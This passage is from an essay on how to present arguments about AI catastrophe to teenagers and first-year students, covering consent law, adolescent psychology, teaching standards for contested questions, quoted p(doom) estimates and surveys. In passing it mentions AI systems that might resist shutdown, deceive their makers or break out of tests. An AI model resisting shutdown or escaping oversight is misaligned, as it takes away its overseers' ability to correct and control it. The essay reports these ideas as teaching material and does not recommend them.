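A parent's permission also has to cover what actually happens at the camp. A parent who signs a form for a mathematics camp has not agreed to the aims that Open Philanthropy had for ESPR unless the form states them. The form should also state who pays for the camp, which adults will be there, whether staff will stay in touch afterwards, and how a pupil can go home early. ESPR takes both minors and adults, so some participants can sign for themselves while others in the same building can't.

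### Personal data and online groups

Data protection law has its own age rules for consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent to use their data, a parent must give or authorise that consent for a child under 16, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Consent to use data on children*. Each country may lower the age to as little as 13. *Digital Age of Consent under the GDPR*, a guide by the compliance firm GDPRLocal, lists 16 for Germany, Ireland and Poland, 15 for France, 14 for Italy and Spain, and 13 for Belgium and Sweden.

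Britain kept *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) after leaving the EU, and its version sets 13 as the age at which children can consent to online services processing their personal data. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers raise that age as far as 16 and require age checks. Preventive and counselling services are exempt, so a helpline for worried teenagers wouldn't need to ask a parent. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires commercial services to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It generally doesn't cover nonprofits, which run most of the programmes in this field.

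These ages do not settle every question of consent. A 13-year-old in Britain can let a website keep their email address, but that does not mean they can agree to a weekly call with a stranger. Even lawful consent may not be entirely free. Leaf, for example, asked teenagers about partners' newsletters on its application forms, and an applicant competing for a place may tick the box to look keen. A good form would include a statement that the answer does not affect selection and a one-line description of what the partner does.

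A Discord server, where members chat by text or voice, combines all of these. Reading the public channels is exposure to ideas, and a 15-year-old doesn't need permission to follow an argument about whether AI can deceive its makers. The organiser's list of members' names and interests is personal data. Private messages and voice calls with adults are activities, even though they happen at home and nobody has signed a form. An organiser who admits minors should find out which members are minors, keep adults' conversations with them in channels that other adults can see, and involve a parent before regular calls begin.

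Governments are tightening the rules for such spaces. Britain's department for digital policy, DCMS, announced in *Childhood first* (2026) that the minimum age for social media accounts will rise to 16 from May 2027. Its earlier *Fact sheet* (2026) said the government didn't intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp, but would restrict strangers' contact with under-16s on other services too and switch it off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Discord has features of both a messaging service and a social network, so organisers shouldn't assume it will be exempt.

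The European Commission has proposed similar restrictions, with a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account and limited accounts under a parent's control for those between 13 and 15 (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The European Parliament and member states have yet to agree. Such laws limit access to social media rather than to the arguments themselves, but they matter here because campaign groups depend so heavily on video. British under-16s may soon be more likely to meet catastrophe arguments at school or at home.

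### What psychologists have measured

Gillick competence and the Convention's "evolving capacities" both assume that judgement improves with age. In *Adolescents’ cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) measured this improvement in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They recruited 5,404 city residents aged 10 to 30 and analysed results from 5,227. Each person took a two-hour set of tests individually.

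The researchers tested cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, by asking people to repeat strings of digits backwards, do a working-memory task and produce as many words as they could in a minute. They measured psychosocial maturity, meaning restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations, with a questionnaire about resisting peer pressure, choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, a card game in which some decks lose money over time, and a planning puzzle in which they timed how long people waited before their first move.

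Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16, with Jordan the main exception, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. They called this difference a "maturity gap" and proposed that the law let people decide for themselves from about 16 when time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to affect them, and from 18 or later when immaturity might distort the decision.

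The gap is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. Age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many 16-year-olds must have shown more restraint than many 25-year-olds. In Jordan and Kenya, the researchers found no significant age pattern in psychosocial maturity. They also tested each person only once, so some of the apparent effect of age could come from differences between generations. A rule based on age can still be reasonable, since an organiser can't give every applicant a two-hour test, but age is a poor measure of a teenager's judgement.

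*A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. It used 23 measures from 17 tasks to assess executive function, the skills people use to plan, hold information in mind and suppress impulses. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and slightly between 15 and 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. This is later than the plateau at 16, but both studies suggest that a 16-year-old working calmly reasons nearly as well as an adult.

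There is less evidence on fear, but it is more relevant. In *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?*, Cohen and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 110 people aged 13 to 25 during a task in which they had to respond to some faces and hold back on others. Participants knew that they might hear a loud, unpleasant noise at some times and might win $100 at others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deficit or Development?*. Under threat of the noise, 18- to 21-year-olds controlled their responses less well than people over 21 and performed much like younger adolescents.

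The experiment gives only modest support to critics, who could say that the later boundary should apply even to hearing a catastrophe argument because the argument is threatening. It tested people's control over a few seconds, as they pressed a button while expecting a noise, whereas a pupil can think about an argument for weeks, look things up and change their mind. The finding is much more relevant to a decision made in the moment, such as signing up at the end of an upsetting film.

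In *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, susceptibility to other people's choices fell steadily with age, with no peak in adolescence. Younger participants followed others partly because they were less sure of their own judgement. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, which followed young people over time, also traced this susceptibility to uncertainty about their own preferences. Participants who moved more towards other people's choices at the start later reported slightly greater improvement in their friendships, so being open to influence may also have benefits.

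If uncertainty makes people follow others, almost everyone, including adults, is easy to lead on AI catastrophe. Young people are probably less able to challenge a confident speaker. The remedy that fits this finding is to help them form their own view before anyone asks them for a commitment.

### Fourteen, sixteen and eighteen

The evidence reasonably supports different norms at 14 and 16. At 14 the ability to reason carefully is still growing quickly, so a parent should normally decide about courses, groups and regular contact with organisers, with the child's assent. The child should not need permission to read or ask questions. At 16 most people can decide well when they aren't rushed, and organisers should take their decisions seriously. A 16-year-old can sensibly choose to take an online course or go to an open meeting. A week away from home still needs a parent's consent, partly because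 of the maturity gap and partly because someone must be responsible for the teenager.

The studies show no sharp change at 18, and the case for drawing a line there is mainly legal and practical. The setting seems to matter at least as much as age. The same 17-year-old is likely to decide better on a Tuesday afternoon, with a fortnight to think, than at one in the morning on the last night of a camp. A programme that moved its important questions to the calmer setting would probably do more good than one that raised its minimum age by a year.

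### A 16-year-old and a parent who objects

Suppose a 16-year-old in England wants to join a group campaigning to halt the development of superintelligence. The group meets weekly in a café, runs a Discord server and holds protests, some of which block roads. Her father has told her not to join.

The Convention mostly favours the daughter. Besides her right to information, she has freedom of association and peaceful assembly under Article 15. Her father keeps a right to guide her, but he must do so in keeping with her "evolving capacities", which gives him less room to forbid things now that she is 16.

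The Gillick competence test also tends to support her. It applies to under-16s, and English law already lets most people of 16 and 17 consent to their own medical treatment. Used as an analogy, the test would be whether she can explain what the group wants, who disagrees with it, how much time membership will take, and how an arrest could affect her later. If she can, her father's disagreement doesn't decide the matter, just as it wouldn't stop a doctor from treating a competent child. If she can only repeat the group's leaflet, she isn't ready to choose.

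The American research model gives the opposite answer. She can't take part without her father's permission, however much she wants to. The models differ because a doctor treats a child for the child's own good, whereas research on children is largely for other people, which is a reason for stricter rules. Campaigning falls between them, since she gains the chance to act on what she believes and the group gains a member and a sympathetic young face. The more the group wants her for its own purposes, the stronger the case for asking her father.

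Under data law, a 16-year-old can agree to receive a group's newsletter anywhere in the EU or Britain, but this doesn't settle whether she should join. According to the psychological evidence, 16-year-olds make choices like whether to attend a meeting about as well as adults when they have several days to decide. They probably make worse decisions than adults about whether to stay in the road when the police arrive. *Safeguarding Children, Young People and Adults at Risk*, from the climate campaign Extinction Rebellion UK, bars pressuring young people to take part in arrestable actions.

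On balance, the group should let her attend meetings and speak. It should keep her away from road-blocking, overnight trips and private messages with adult members unless her father agrees, and it should encourage her to keep talking to him. If he asks whether she attends, nobody should lie to him. His refusal would count for more if she were 14. She would then ordinarily have to wait to join, though he couldn't reasonably stop her reading.

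His reasons also matter. If he thinks the whole subject is nonsense, she can disagree with him and still come. If she has stopped sleeping since she found the server, the group has reason to slow down, whatever her rights are. If she is afraid of him, the usual advice to involve parents could put her in danger, so the organiser should report the concern to the child protection authorities, as the NSPCC guidance requires of people who work with children.

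### First-year students as new adults

Most first-year students are adults and don't need anyone's permission. A parent can object to an 18-year-old joining an AI safety group but can't stop them. An organiser who calls a worried student's parents without asking the student first is treating an adult as a child. Any extra care therefore has to come from the organiser, through how and when the group asks things of students, not through rules about what they may hear.

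The need for such care with new adults is less clear than claims about their unfinished brains suggest. The study by Cohen and colleagues had only 110 participants, many of them not between 18 and 21. Executive function is nearly mature by the time students arrive. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* found that older people were more easily swayed towards impulsive choices than young adults, so suggestibility is not unique to the young. An organiser who protected only young people on those grounds would have to explain why older people did not get the same protection.

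Other facts about first-year students are better reasons for giving them extra consideration. *Differences in the Efficiency of Cognitive Control across Young Adulthood* notes that depression and generalised anxiety disorder are among the conditions most prevalent between 18 and 25. Many students have also just left home and know hardly anyone, so the first group to befriend them may become most of their social life. A 40-year-old who has just moved alone to a new city would be vulnerable in some of the same ways and should get the same consideration.

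The medical paper *Facial transplantation in emerging adulthood*, on a drastic operation with lifelong risks, says that people in this age group can make difficult, nuanced decisions, but that doctors should still consider their stage of development when a procedure will change their lives. Joining a reading group carries no comparable risk, and students can leave whenever they want. Giving up a degree is much closer to surgery, though easier to reverse, because it affects the choices a student will have later. Organisers should take more care when students have more to lose, and a casual discussion requires very little.

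Some first-year students are 17, which makes them minors in most countries, and their parents may be hundreds of miles away. A university group can welcome them to its meetings like anyone else, but before a residential retreat it should ask students their ages and get a parent's agreement for any who are minors.

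## Presenting expert disagreement fairly

Even with a fortnight to think, a 16-year-old can decide badly if the adult who explained the subject gave a lopsided account of what experts believe. Few pupils would notice, since most could not name an AI researcher. Teachers of politics, religion and history have faced this problem for much longer, and the standards they debate apply fairly well to AI.

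### Standards for open questions

For decades many Germans suspected civics teachers of slipping their own politics into lessons. In 1976 the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg held a conference on the subject in Beutelsbach. The educators did not agree on what civics was for, but the minute-taker, Wehling, wrote up some principles they seemed to share. Reinhardt (2016) reports in *The Beutelsbach Consensus* that German civics teachers have long since accepted these principles.

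Under the Beutelsbach Consensus, teachers may not overwhelm students by catching them off guard, by any means, so that they adopt an opinion before they can form their own. Teachers must also present a subject as controversial if it is controversial among scholars and politicians. Students should learn to work out their own interests in a political situation and how they might influence it. Later educators added that students should consider other people's interests too.

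A lesson on AI catastrophe could overwhelm students without containing a false statement, for instance by opening with a film about the last day of humanity before presenting the arguments. The principle about influence is a good reason not to leave pupils alarmed with nothing to do about it, but it doesn't justify a speaker handing round a petition, because pupils are supposed to work out for themselves what they want.

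In England, sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 require state schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views and to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation when political issues come up. Similar rules bind academies and private schools. The government's guidance on these duties, *Political impartiality in schools* (issued in 2022 and updated in 2025), draws on a 2007 case in which the court took "partisan" to mean one-sided and "political views" to mean views expressed for a political purpose, such as changing the law. On that reading, explaining why a machine might resist shutdown isn't political, but calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence is.

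Under the guidance, teachers should be "fair and dispassionate" and, where practical, offer at least two significantly different perspectives, though not necessarily for equal time. A lesson on whether to intervene in a war, for example, shouldn't consist only of arguments for intervening. By the same reasoning, a panel would be one-sided if one speaker wanted a pause, another a treaty and a third licences for AI companies, even if they disagreed with each other.

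Schools also remain responsible for what visitors tell their pupils. The guidance gives the example of a women's group that visits to talk about the history of feminism and has a live petition on its website for quotas on company boards. The school can invite the group but must not let pupils sign the petition during the session. A teacher should stay in the room and, if the visitor is one-sided, teach a follow-up lesson. If the pupils are too young to understand that a view is contested, the visitor shouldn't express it to them. An AI campaign group could visit a sixth form on these terms without much difficulty, but a class of nine-year-olds may be too young to understand that the group's views are contested.

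Neither the Beutelsbach Consensus nor English law helps teachers much in deciding which questions are open. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand proposed a test, the epistemic criterion, which *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) explains roughly as follows. If a claim is known to be true, teachers should teach it as true. If it is known to be false, they should correct pupils who believe it. If nobody knows, but the claim has enough support to be a live option, they should help pupils understand it without trying to make them believe or disbelieve it. Hand reconsidered the objections in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends the test.

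Hand defines directive teaching by what the teacher intends. Tillson finds this unsatisfying because two teachers could behave identically and only one of them be at fault. A teacher can also promote a view without meaning to, so Tillson looks at conduct as well, such as which answers a teacher marks wrong or nods at. A teacher who nods at the frightened pupils and asks only the sceptical ones for evidence is promoting a view, even unintentionally. Warnick and Smith object that the test is too rigid and propose "soft-directive" teaching as a middle way.

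Tillson keeps the test even for what he calls momentous propositions, where people stand to lose a great deal by being wrong. He thinks letting pupils go on believing a falsehood about such matters is immoral as well as bad teaching. Human extinction is about as momentous as a subject can be, but the claims in the catastrophe argument must still be known before anyone may teach them as true. Tillson (2023) later defended a separate "momentousness criterion" alongside the epistemic one in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*. High stakes are a strong reason to teach about AI catastrophe, but only evidence can justify teaching a particular answer.

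### When teachers say what they think

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied American high school pupils and their social studies teachers for *The Political Classroom* (2015). The teachers were evenly split on whether it was appropriate to share their political views with pupils. Hess and McAvoy report in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom* that 79% of pupils thought it was fine, and about 77% didn't expect to adopt the teacher's view. They also didn't find classes drifting towards their teacher's politics, although in some schools pupils and teachers had agreed from the start.

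The 23% of pupils who thought they would probably move towards their teacher's view were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. More pupils, 41%, suspected that their classmates would change their minds, which suggests that people think others are more easily influenced than they are. Pupils whose teachers kept their views to themselves felt that they had to think harder and were more likely to feel a responsibility to take part. Almost all pupils supported their own teacher's policy, whatever it was (in a follow-up, 297 agreed with it and 12 disagreed), so an organiser can't take pupils' approval as a sign that the policy is right.

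These findings probably understate the influence of a teacher who talks about AI. Most pupils arrive with some political loyalties from home, but nearly all of them know little about whether a machine could deceive its makers, like the less informed participants in the research.

In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (2017), McAvoy distinguishes sharing a view, as one among many, from advocating it, which means trying to persuade others. Pupils who liked their teachers to share their views still objected to preaching. She also describes what she and Hess call "political seepage", as when an economics teacher remarks mid-lecture that the economy has improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they're talking about. The teacher probably thinks this is a plain fact, and some pupils will take it as one. Teachers typically don't remember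 making such remarks. A computing teacher does the same thing by joking that nobody will need a pension, or that only people who watch too many films worry about killer robots.

A teacher who is asked "Do you think AI will kill us?" can reasonably answer, preferably after the class has worked through the arguments, and should add who disagrees and why. Under guidance in England, which is a little stricter, teachers should generally not share personal political views unless they are confident that doing so won't promote those views.

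Reinhardt thinks the need for the teacher's opinion depends on the class. If pupils already disagree, the teacher need only moderate. If they all agree, the teacher should supply the missing view. If they are bored, the teacher may provoke them with a forceful opinion, even one the teacher doesn't hold, and explain the tactic later. That last tactic is a bad idea when the subject is AI catastrophe. A pupil who hears a trusted adult say that everyone will probably be dead by 2040 may remember the claim but forget that it was a teaching device, and a pupil who leaves early will miss the explanation.

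### What is settled and what people dispute

Hand's test gives a muddled answer when applied to "the AI catastrophe argument" as a whole, because the argument is a chain of claims. A teacher can teach some of them as fact, such as that there is no reliable way to align superintelligence and that models have broken out of their tests. The International AI Safety Report's finding about current systems belongs in the same lesson, as does Axios's finding that experts generally agreed today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. Treating any of this as a matter of opinion misleads the class, just as announcing that doom is certain would.

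People disagree about the rest for different reasons. Some disputes are about evidence, such as what we can infer about a much more capable system from a break-out in a test, or whether agents built on language models could ever become superintelligent. Newport denies that they could. Researchers can make progress on these disputes through experiments.

Some expert disagreements are about forecasts, such as whether superintelligence will arrive by 2035, or whether governments would act in time if it went wrong. Nobody can settle these by experiment, but the class can look at how accurate people's past predictions were and how much their current answers depend on assumptions about politics.

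People's views on what to do about AI depend on their values as well as their risk estimates. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk, who puts it at around 20%, founded an AI company. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% may still want the whole industry to stop. These people differ over how much risk is acceptable, who is entitled to impose it, and what a rival would do in their place. Gebru's complaint that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is also largely about priorities, and she could still hold it if she came to accept the higher estimates.

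Sorting claims into these kinds is a good exercise for 15-year-olds. "A system with the wrong aims would resist being switched off" sounds like a fact but rests on theory and a few experiments. "Ten per cent is too big a risk to take" contains a number, but it is a value judgement that no discovery about AI would settle.

Hess and McAvoy would teach a question as open if it has reached ballots, courts, legislatures or political movements, a test they call the politically authentic criterion. It can conflict with Hand's test, because politicians sometimes fight over things that scientists have settled. On AI the two tests mostly give the same answer. Whether to halt development is open by either standard, with campaigners lobbying on one side and companies funding political committees on the other. The tests would differ if a politician denied that the break-outs had happened, because Hand's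 would still have teachers treat them as fact.

### The numbers people quote

A p(doom) figure means little unless readers know what counts as doom, by when, and on what conditions. Axios found that some people mean literal extinction by the term, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists some of the higher estimates and their conditions in a note. Other figures appear in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) and in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal.

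| Who | Estimate | Of what, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", with no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reportedly) | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% in one list, 10–20% in another | Extinction after losing control; "doom" |
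| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% (in 2023) | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | "Doom", with no date |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans killed within a decade |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Hinton appears with two different figures, 10% and 50%, so a speaker could accurately quote the lower one to calm a class or the higher one to alarm it. Paul Christiano gave no number in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A speaker shouldn't convert that into a percentage.

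Estimates tend to lose their conditions as people repeat them. Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, but the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no time frame. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) rightly warns that the 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim, but a few paragraphs after quoting the figure, it gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early. If a writer criticizing the number's false precision can get it wrong, a teenager repeating it probably will too.

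The treaty proposal is an example of selective citation. It describes "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, and cites Bengio, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of prominent people, and a survey. These sources are real, but the passage omits LeCun and everyone else who thinks the danger is remote. That is ordinary advocacy in a document arguing for a treaty, but a teacher who copied the paragraph onto a slide headed "What experts think" would be presenting a campaigner's case as a summary of the field.

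### What surveys found

Surveys are the obvious alternative to hand-picking experts, but presenting their results takes nearly as much care. The most widely quoted survey is now dated. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those they had invited. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

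A class can see how one set of answers yields such different headlines by working through an invented survey in which ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because the two highest answers pull it up. Four of the ten answers are at least 10%. So a speaker could truthfully announce that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in twenty, that researchers on average put it at about one in six, or that four in ten researchers put it at one in ten or higher. Giving the median together with the spread would be fairest, since the disagreement is itself one of the main findings.

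The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that when it asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, as one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million. Presumably many people have no settled probability in mind, and 5% feels like a small number when they are asked for a percentage.

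Survey results also depend on who answers. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes forecasters of whom three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. Epoch AI characterised them as roughly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, a common outlook among people who work on AI safety. People who choose to work on a danger usually think it is serious. The opposite bias is also possible, because someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might not choose to build it.

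*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes the newest survey to make headlines, which appeared in November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result concerns policy, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction. A speaker should present the survey to a class only after finding the number of respondents, the response rate and the exact question.

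Many pupils will check what they hear by asking a chatbot. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models' answers centred on about 10%, twice the human median, and almost all of the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Because the models learned from much of the same writing, including the writing about p(doom), their answers are far from 241 independent opinions, though a pupil may be impressed that so many agree.

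### An hour at Harvard

Very few studies have measured how a single session on AI catastrophe affects an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured this at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learned from human writing. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

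People answered the same anonymous questions before and after, using a version of the 2023 question with fixed ranges instead of free answers. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
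|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Confidence also rose, by 0.3 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Before the event, people's estimates did not depend on how familiar they were with the subject, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates.

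The study has serious limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and began with a median of 50%, ten times that of the researchers in 2023. They also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. The expert result amounts to two people lowering their answers. Some people may have felt obliged to give the speaker a higher number, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. The audience rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, which may have changed how some judged it. Only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates. The study did not include a comparison talk by an equally good sceptical speaker, who might have moved newcomers just as far the other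 way.

Even so, the result should make organisers a little uneasy. Although the event was more balanced than many, with a moderator who had prepared objections, not one of the 15 people who had heard only a little moved downwards. This doesn't make the session improper, since a good argument ought to move people and, if Soares is right, they moved towards the truth. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a newcomer who had understood the disagreement among specialists might well feel less sure after an hour than before. An organiser could ask about confidence at the end of a session and treat a large jump as a sign that the audience hadn't taken in the objections.

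The same event shows how a headline depends on who is asked. Before their talk, Kestin and Soares used the wording of the 2023 statement to ask the audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the audience, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The surveys were taken in different years as well as with different people, but "Harvard audience overwhelmingly backs action on AI extinction" and "most Harvard students don't back it" would both have been accurate at the time.

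### Two explanations for 15-year-olds

Suppose a speaker has one minute with a class of 15-year-olds. The following script uses only selected experts.

> Several companies are racing to build AI that's smarter than any human, and the people who know most about it are scared. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, has put the chance that it wipes us out at 50%. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the same figure. A researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies building it, says the chance that it kills everyone within ten years is more than 10%, and admits his company doesn't have a plan yet for controlling it. Would you get on a plane with those odds? These systems have already broken out of the tests that were meant to hold them. This autumn, more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow down or stop. In ten years you'll be 25, and nobody asked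 you whether you wanted to take this risk.

The next script tries to meet the standard in about the same time.

> Some companies are trying to build AI that beats people at nearly everything. If they manage it, but its goals aren't quite the same as ours, it might resist being switched off, because then it couldn't reach its goals. We might not be able to stop it. Some people who build AI are very worried about this. Others think it's really unlikely, because today's methods may never get that far, or because companies could stop making the risky kind. AI systems have already got out of tests meant to hold them, but a big international report this year found that today's AI can't take over. So people are mostly arguing about future systems, which nobody can test yet. In 2023, researchers guessed the chance of a disaster that big. Half said 5% or less, and some said much more. What would you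 want to find out before you made up your mind?

Nothing in the selective script is invented, but it gives only the higher of Hinton's two figures and leaves out everyone who doubts the danger. It puts Irving's undated estimate next to Hubinger's ten-year one as if they measured the same thing, and uses a survey about policy to support a claim about danger. It also contains no argument, so a pupil who hears it learns that important people are frightened but could not explain to a friend why a machine would want to harm anyone. The line about the plane and the last two sentences take the place of reasons, and under the Beutelsbach Consensus they come close to overwhelming the listener.

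The fairer script explains the mechanism first, so pupils have something to object to. It includes doubters' reasons and gives the number with its date and spread. A worried researcher could still complain that a three-year-old median understates present concern, and that "a disaster that big" is a bland way to describe extinction. The script also sounds less memorable, and some of the class will have stopped listening before the end. A speaker could fairly make it more vivid by telling the story of one break-out in detail, as long as the international report's finding stays in.

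### False balance and one-sidedness

People who fear catastrophe often object that this kind of script, by giving doubters equal standing, repeats what broadcasters once did with climate change, when they gave a scientist and a denier five minutes each. Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that any lesson built around the warnings of famous people presents speculation as science.

Under England's guidance, teachers needn't present unsubstantiated claims that people aren't changing the climate, because the science is not a political issue. The possible solutions may be a political issue, so teachers should present those in a balanced way. AI catastrophe is only partly comparable. The climate consensus rests on a long record of measurements, whereas researchers who agree about what present AI systems do still give very different odds that future ones will cause a catastrophe. Teachers who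 left out the doubters would therefore imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

Balance doesn't require giving time to every opinion. A teacher should correct a pupil who says that AI can only repeat what people typed into it, or one who says scientists have proved we're all going to die.

A class debate on "Will AI kill us all?" is probably the most common way to create false balance by accident. One team has to argue yes and the other no, but very few researchers would fit on either team. The median researcher in 2023 thought extinction or something like it was unlikely but didn't rule it out, and neither team represents someone who thinks a one in twenty chance of losing everything is intolerable. Teachers would do better to have students debate a decision, such as whether companies should need permission to build systems beyond a certain ability, because people who agree about the odds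 can take opposite sides.

A campaign group or an AI safety group, whose members mostly share a view and may rarely hear it challenged, is more likely to be one-sided. It should ask a convinced sceptic to read its material before it reaches a school. A head teacher who fears complaints is more likely to settle for "some say this, some say that", which leaves pupils with the impression that nothing can be known. The school should instead teach the reasons behind each view and which of them look stronger so far. The guidance lets teachers critically assess the evidence for political claims, provided they don't draw pupils to a single conclusion.

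### Short video

Most teenagers will meet the argument in a clip much shorter than either script. The strongest defence of using the format is *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* by ratorthodox, who is uneasy about short videos. In it, ratorthodox explains the decision to run, with the writer Aella, a July 2026 fellowship called plzdontkillus for people willing to post a short video every day. They wanted creators who were younger, more often female, less technical and better at going viral than the usual advocates. ratorthodox concedes that the videos will on average meet lower standards of reasoning than the movement's essays.

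Its author thinks people who spread alarm owe the public unusual care, and calls the author's own cause a "moral panic" because promoters of past panics were just as sure they were right. After at least one violent attack on Sam Altman or his family in April 2026, apparently by someone with similar beliefs about AI, the author spent eight hours reconsidering the project and concluded that if private companies are gambling with everyone's lives, it is better for more people to know, even from imperfect videos. The fellowship would forbid misleading content and incitement to violence. The author would tell creators when they got a simple fact wrong, and would eventually disown any who kept doing so.

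The post's most useful idea is the distinction between features that get people to watch an argument and features that make them believe it. A good-looking presenter or an odd opening shot may only win attention. When Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in his title, he won attention but also changed what viewers thought the experiment had found. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because, as the post acknowledges, videos spread when they make people feel something, especially anger. A viewer who arrives angry is not in a good state to weigh an argument. The post discusses reach mainly as a way to build political will, which is defensible for a campaign aimed at adults. If many of the new viewers are 14, the creator also has to consider what the video does for them.

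A 20-second clip is too short for the fairer script, but it can avoid the worst faults of the selective one. It can make one accurate claim, with "some researchers think" where that is true. It can also say that other researchers disagree, which takes about two seconds, and name the group that paid for the clip. Numbers are better left out, because the clip has no room for the date, event and conditions that give them meaning.

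Each clip about AI catastrophe has to be fair to a viewer who never sees a second one. Creators sometimes reply that balance comes from everything a viewer watches. The English guidance does allow schools to present a range of views over time, but a teacher knows what the class heard last week and can add what was missing. Someone who posts a clip doesn't know what the viewer will watch next, and if a teenager watches one frightening clip to the end, a recommendation system may well supply another.

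Teachers can also bring the clips into the classroom. The guidance allows schools to use one-sided material as an illustration if pupils understand what it is. A class could spend half an hour on a viral video, listing which experts it quotes, who they disagree with, and what the odds refer to. That would probably protect pupils better than trying to keep such videos from them.

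## Limiting fear and distress

An accurate, balanced lesson on AI catastrophe can still keep a 14-year-old awake. Hearing the doubters' reasons may reduce the fear, but the pupil has still learned that some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Organisers therefore need norms about fear as well as fairness. Psychologists have run experiments on frightening messages for some seventy years, nearly always to find out whether the messages persuade people, but teachers also need to know whether they do harm.

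### How a frightening message works

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into acting. In one widely used theory, the Extended Parallel Process Model, listeners first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could manage it (self-efficacy).

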